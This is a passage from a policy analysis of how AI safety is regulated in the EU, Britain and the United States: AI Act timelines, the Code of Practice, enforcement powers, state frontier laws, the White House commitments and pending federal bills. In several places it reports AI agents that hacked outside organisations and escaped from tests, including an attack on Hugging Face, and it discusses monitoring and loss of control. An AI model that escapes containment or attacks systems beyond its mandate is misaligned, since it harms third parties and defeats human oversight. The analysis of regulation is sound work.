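The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, more than a year before the duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026. The standards bodies missed the deadline, and many member states were late in setting up their authorities. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that in November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date for each group. The legislators instead made those final dates the fixed starting dates. Companies can now plan for a known date, but the duties would not start sooner if the standards were ready early.

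These dates were in force in December 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on abusive imagery; systems already on sale must mark AI-generated content |
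| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The delay shows how much a goal-based law can depend on detailed methods. The goals were ready in 2024, but legislators decided that companies could not reasonably meet them without the standards.

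Older systems are also exempt. If the hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until its developer significantly changes the design. A developer might hurry to release a tool before the deadline and then avoid improving it. Most software changes too often for this to work for long, but the authorities will have to decide which changes are significant.

### The Code of Practice

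The Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material.

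The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter has four main parts:

- *A framework.* The developer defines measurable tiers of risk, explains which safeguards each tier triggers, and names who is responsible. It reviews the framework at least once a year and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.
- *A report on each model.* By the release date, the developer sends the AI Office its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, its safety margins, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report may be up to 15 working days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report.
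- *Independent evaluation.* Qualified outsiders test the model as well. The developer may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
- *Incident reports.* A first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

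The model report is close to a safety case because it has to contain the argument as well as the evidence. This is a considerable improvement on publishing a list of test scores. But the developer still sets its own level of acceptable risk and needs nobody's approval before release. The outside evaluators test the model but don't have to check whether the company followed its framework, and only the AI Office can check that for every signatory.

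Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X, the company behind Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. Euronews (2025) reported that companies outside the code could expect more scrutiny. Signatories can use the code as evidence of compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

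### Enforcement since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could deal with model developers only informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Refusing to provide information or blocking a test can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

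For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. By the earlier formula, that would deter the developer from skipping a €50 million test programme even if the chance of detection were only 10%. California's limit is far lower, at $1 million per violation.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the other maximum fines as 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for misleading an authority. The lower fine for misleading an authority is a weakness for high-risk systems, because a developer might save money by lying to hide a breach that carries a 3% fine. For general-purpose models, the 3% limit also covers misleading information.

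The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over applications built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. The Office can order the company to keep records, and it can copy those records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and charge a daily penalty until the company complies. But its inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers keep their researchers and servers in the United States. For those developers, the inspection power will matter less than the power to demand documents.

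The Commission began with requests for information. The AI Office sent the first on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name the recipients and left out some developers with which it was already in close contact, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December it had apparently not fined a model developer or recalled a model.

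The first hard case concerns unreleased models. In October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article says the incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it never intended a real-world test. The Commission could answer that an agent attacking a real company is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended.

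The legislature should settle this explicitly, since some of the most serious risks now arise before release. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts that a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. A clear duty to report incidents that occur during internal testing would prevent that from happening again.

Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to read the reports of a handful of developers, but hardly enough to repeat many of their tests. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

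### Too much process?

Critics say that the Act prescribes too much process for a law presented as risk-based. Its categories depend mostly on what a system is for, so the developer of a tool that ranks ten applicants has the same basic duties as the developer of one that screens a million. The Act requires a quality-management system with 13 elements, and a developer could document all of them without making its tool any fairer. Similarly, British industrial sites with environmental management systems kept better records than similar sites without them but had no fewer accidents. The EU's legislators acknowledged in 2026 that compliance was more burdensome than expected.

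They attributed this to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, and they defended the requirements themselves. AI has risks that ordinary product law doesn't address, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and a company can add the new checks to its existing quality system. Smaller companies may use a simplified technical file. The amendments also dropped a proposed compulsory template for post-sale monitoring plans, so each developer can design a plan to suit its own organisation.

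The defence is convincing about records, because an authority that can't measure a result directly needs evidence of how the developer pursued it. It is less convincing about goals. The original Act required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendments, companies need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and no individual has to reach a particular level. The legislators lightened the duty by removing the required result and keeping the required activity. They could instead have defined the result more clearly and let companies drop any activity that didn't help achieve it.

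### The British approach

Britain went the other way. In 2023 the government published five principles for AI in every sector:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

The principles are not law. Existing regulators, such as those for finance, communications and data protection, apply them through the powers they already have. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but has not enacted them.

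This approach has advantages. A financial regulator understands lending better than a general AI authority would, and can decide what fairness requires in that setting. Britain also doesn't have to wait for technical standards before applying its existing laws to AI. Its equality law, for example, already sets a legal goal by prohibiting discrimination in hiring, whether a person or a program ranks the applicants.

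The records are much less complete. If a British bank uses an AI agent built on an American model to handle loan applications, the regulator can examine the bank's controls and hold a named senior manager responsible. Reed and colleagues find that the British regimes they studied rely mainly on this kind of internal governance, in which a company identifies risks, adds safeguards, monitors for failures and corrects them. But the bank can't record a flaw it doesn't know about, and if the developer found during testing that the model invents reasons for refusing loans, no general British AI law would require the developer to keep that result or tell the bank.

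The bank can ask for test results in its contract, though a small lender has little bargaining power against a frontier developer. Reed and colleagues cite a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, which warned that delegating work to AI could make it hard to tell who is responsible for an outcome. They argue that checking a company's conduct afterwards is not an effective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously, because the agent may have made thousands of decisions by then.

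An employer that uses a hiring tool is in a similar position. Data-protection law may require it to assess the risks of using applicants' personal data, but no AI statute requires a technical file, automatic logs or an assessment of the tool. A rejected applicant has a right not to be discriminated against but may have very little evidence to prove that discrimination occurred.

The largest gap in British regulation is frontier development. Training a powerful model is not a regulated activity in Britain, so no regulator has a general duty to review the developer's safety framework, its security or its decision to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation, but it can't compel a developer to hand over a model or a decision record. A company that sells the same model in the UK and the EU must justify its safety to the EU's AI Office, but British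 regulators have no automatic right to read that justification.

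## How the United States applies the model

The United States, where most frontier developers are headquartered, has no federal statute on frontier AI. A few states require developers to write and follow safety frameworks, and six companies have made unenforceable promises to the White House. Several stronger bills are pending in Congress, one of which would write an unusual safety goal into federal law.

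### California's law and its relatives

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside testers, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover models that only the developer's staff use. The developer publishes a report with each new model and, normally every three months, sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

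The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be, so it is a management-based requirement without a goal, and it gives developers an incentive to promise little.

New York's RAISE Act came closer to a goal. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a broad principle, and courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and replaced most of the text with California's. The two laws now differ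 mainly in their deadlines and penalties:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
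| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The third law is Illinois's SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which explains one of the federal bills, groups SB 315 with the other two laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

The weakest part of the state laws may be their definition of an incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, points out that the California and New York definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. This helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a report. If developers don't have to report stolen weights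 until someone is hurt, the authority will learn of the theft far too late to do anything about it.

Little is known about how well developers have complied. The best-documented dispute is still the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, which outsiders can't settle. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, but it will be anonymised and won't show whether developers followed their frameworks. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies keep their safety commitments.

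An outside audit, which legislators dropped from SB 53, would supply some of that insight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which states that "transparency alone is insufficient." The California report's example is the tobacco industry, where companies misled the public despite the available evidence.

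### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Meta signed it despite having refused to sign any of the EU's code of practice. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the code, are not among its signatories.

The commitment has four layers:

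- *Internal controls* on what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- *Internal monitoring* by staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems.
- *An external auditor* to assess the controls.
- *A committee of independent board members* to review reports on how the controls are working.

This resembles how American companies handle their accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, except that no public body inspects the auditors and no law punishes a company that ignores them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

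The second layer works only if managers listen to their monitors. At about the same time, as Duball also notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. A monitoring team that can only send warnings would have been ignored too.

The administration has put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of the commitment. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It still told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force seems able to do little to a company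 that fails to report, beyond embarrassing it or asking another agency to investigate.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears in its place.)

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
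| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

The companies had four weeks to find auditors, and the field has very few. The auditors will start a month before any control standards exist, and each company will write its own. Starting early could be useful if the auditor criticises the draft standards, but if it waits for the finished version, it will only check conformity with whatever the company chose to promise.

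The five items leave most of the important questions open, including who is qualified to be an auditor, whether the auditor may judge if the controls are good enough, and who outside the company will see the findings. The auditors have no deadline, and the last item commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting. A company that missed every deadline would face no penalty.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have had one for decades, but the SEC approves its rules and can discipline it. Without a similar supervisor, six competitors would agree among themselves how strict to be. The White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

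### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. On 23 July they introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has all five parts of goal-based regulation.

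**Goal.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Its definition of a catastrophe closely follows California's. Both laws cover only catastrophes in which a model helps with weapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, or evades control.

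This at least requires a result, which the state laws do not, but it sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring benefits of $50 billion a year, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer declined to buy a $100 million safeguard that would halve the risk. Britain's "reasonably practicable" test would require the safeguard, because $100 million is far from grossly disproportionate to the $5 billion of expected harm it would prevent.

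The calculation also weighs benefits to the developer and its customers against deaths among people who may never have used the model. The developer knows most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. Nobody can measure the risk. An auditor would find it much easier to apply a tolerated probability, even an arbitrary one.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers would choose their own thresholds and safeguards within those requirements. The bill copies California's rule on changing a framework, so a developer could still weaken a promise and explain the change afterward.

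A developer would publish its framework and a report on each new model, and would send the Under Secretary a summary of risks from internal use about every three months. It would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as serious incidents even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would presumably have qualified. The bill does not require a framework to cover keeping records of failed tests or staff objections, which an auditor would badly need, but the Under Secretary could add that requirement.

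**Audit.** The bill separates the conformity audit from the adequacy audit and requires both, though not from everyone:

| | Conformity audit | Adequacy audit |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development |
| Question | Did the developer substantially follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough to reach the goal? |
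| Who asks it | A competent third party | A verifier licensed by the Under Secretary |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | The same |

The developer picks both checkers. It may not tie payment for the conformity audit to the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The adequacy report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for it to be softened before the government sees it.

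A licensed verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to miss the goal, unless it had pointed out the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This would give the verifier a further reason not to approve a dubious plan. It would also encourage the verifier to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, and the two or three serious ones might be hard to find in a list of 90. The Under Secretary could ask verifiers to rank the weaknesses by seriousness.

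**Enforcement.** The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a court treated a skipped test programme as a violation that continues until the developer runs the tests, the maximum would reach $50 million after 50 days. A penalty of about that size is needed to deter a developer from skipping a $5 million programme when the chance of detection is 10%.

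The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. It is sensible that the power covers internal use and that orders lapse unless renewed, but "imminent" is a high bar for a model whose dangers are uncertain.

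### Who liked the July bill, and who didn't

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for licensing verifiers rather than writing technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, the organisation where Ball was a fellow, which has promoted a competitive market of verifiers for some time. In an endorsement on Capitol Releases, he said that fixed rules won't work, even if they are perfect, and that such a market will.

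The sharpest dispute was over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The July bill, written with the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it do more harm than good.

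In July the trade was better than that, because the federal duties were stricter than the state duties they replaced. But pre-emption is riskier than it looks, because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient. If a company could build a dangerous model in 2029 with a tenth of today's computation, the model would fall outside the federal law, and the states could not require their own audits.

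### Three bills in December

By December the politics had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

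| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | No binding federal safety standard | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Choice of method | The developer's, within minimum requirements | Widest of the three December bills | Subject to approval before release | The developer's, unless the standards or limits on growth restrict it |
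| Who checks | A third-party auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Strongest sanction | Temporary order to stop, with fines of $10 million a day | Government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Secretary of Commerce can block release; liability to third parties |
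| State laws | Overrides them on audits, transparency and incident reports | Leaves stronger ones alone | Leaves stronger ones alone | Leaves stronger ones alone |

The revised FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. Its verifiers would have no binding federal standard to apply, so much would depend on their judgement and on who hires them. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

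MONITOR is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that an executive order in June told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. A statute would at least make the criteria public and give developers a right to challenge a refusal.

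Licensing can be goal-based, as it is for British nuclear plants, if the applicant has to prove a result and may choose how. If the regulator instead approves models for passing a fixed list of tests, developers will train for the tests. Schiff seems to favor continuous oversight. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued for making them compulsory.

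SAFE AI goes furthest towards government-set standards. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or externally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, roughly described the purpose of a compliance record in saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

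Whether the draft is goal-based will depend on the standards. A standard that a model may help an amateur to make a weapon in at most one of 10,000 expert attempts would let developers choose their method, while a standard that they must filter training data with a particular tool would dictate it. The government would have to choose between these two kinds of standard for each danger, and Schuett and colleagues' four questions would be a good way to choose.

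SAFE AI also contains a duty that the other bills lack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could require a company to set and stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban AI research that runs entirely without people.

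A bound on capabilities is a performance standard, while a bound on inputs, such as computation, is closer to a prescriptive rule. Inputs are easier to measure because an auditor can check electricity bills, whereas there is no agreed unit for gains in capability. The wording also requires the company to specify the bounds. Unless CAISI can reject bounds that are too loose, a developer that expects its models to improve fivefold in a year could promise to stay below tenfold.

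An ambitious version of the draft's liability rule would make developers liable to outsiders for unintended actions that their models take against them. If an agent attacked a hospital, the hospital could receive compensation without proving that the developer had been careless. This would partly separate compensation from punishment.

Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, the main duties would not begin until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the draft's biggest problem. A shorter period would help only if CAISI could hire evaluators faster, and the EU's experience with late standards suggests that the delay might grow.

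Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, Duball reports, and Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on it "elusive".

### What the developers proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in 2026. It would put a requirement for assessment in front of each frontier release, rely on CAISI and private assessors, and keep developers liable for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour, meaning a general protection from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up critique of the blueprint, accepts much of this but doubts three points:

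- *Capacity.* The requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep pace with releases, so it has little force until the agency has the staff and tools.
- *Assessors.* OpenAI assumes a market of private assessors that does not exist yet. With roughly five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent.
- *Liability.* The blueprint states liability for severe harms as a single principle. Everything else depends on it for consequences, and somebody still has to turn it into a workable standard.

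A court would have to decide what counts as severe harm, whether the model caused it, and whether it is a defence that the developer took care, until somebody else settles these questions.

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act.

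Outside evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk, but no one would license the evaluators, and they could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence for that prediction, even though auditors there needed certificates.

The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a dangerous model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft bill does not require the court to consider the harm of not stopping the model. States could not suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds either, so Calvin thinks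 the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. It would override state laws too, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This is the opposite of Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles and add detail as knowledge improves.

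Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on FRONTIER in some areas, including security protocols, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research. Involving a court also has some merit, because an official who can halt a model can also punish a company for its politics. The administration had targeted Anthropic before, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. But the July FRONTIER Act addressed the danger of political punishment by making orders expire and requiring the Secretary to justify them at a hearing. It also let the government act before the dispute was settled, which matters a great deal when a model is already attacking other companies' computers.

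Anthropic conceded part of the criticism. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.
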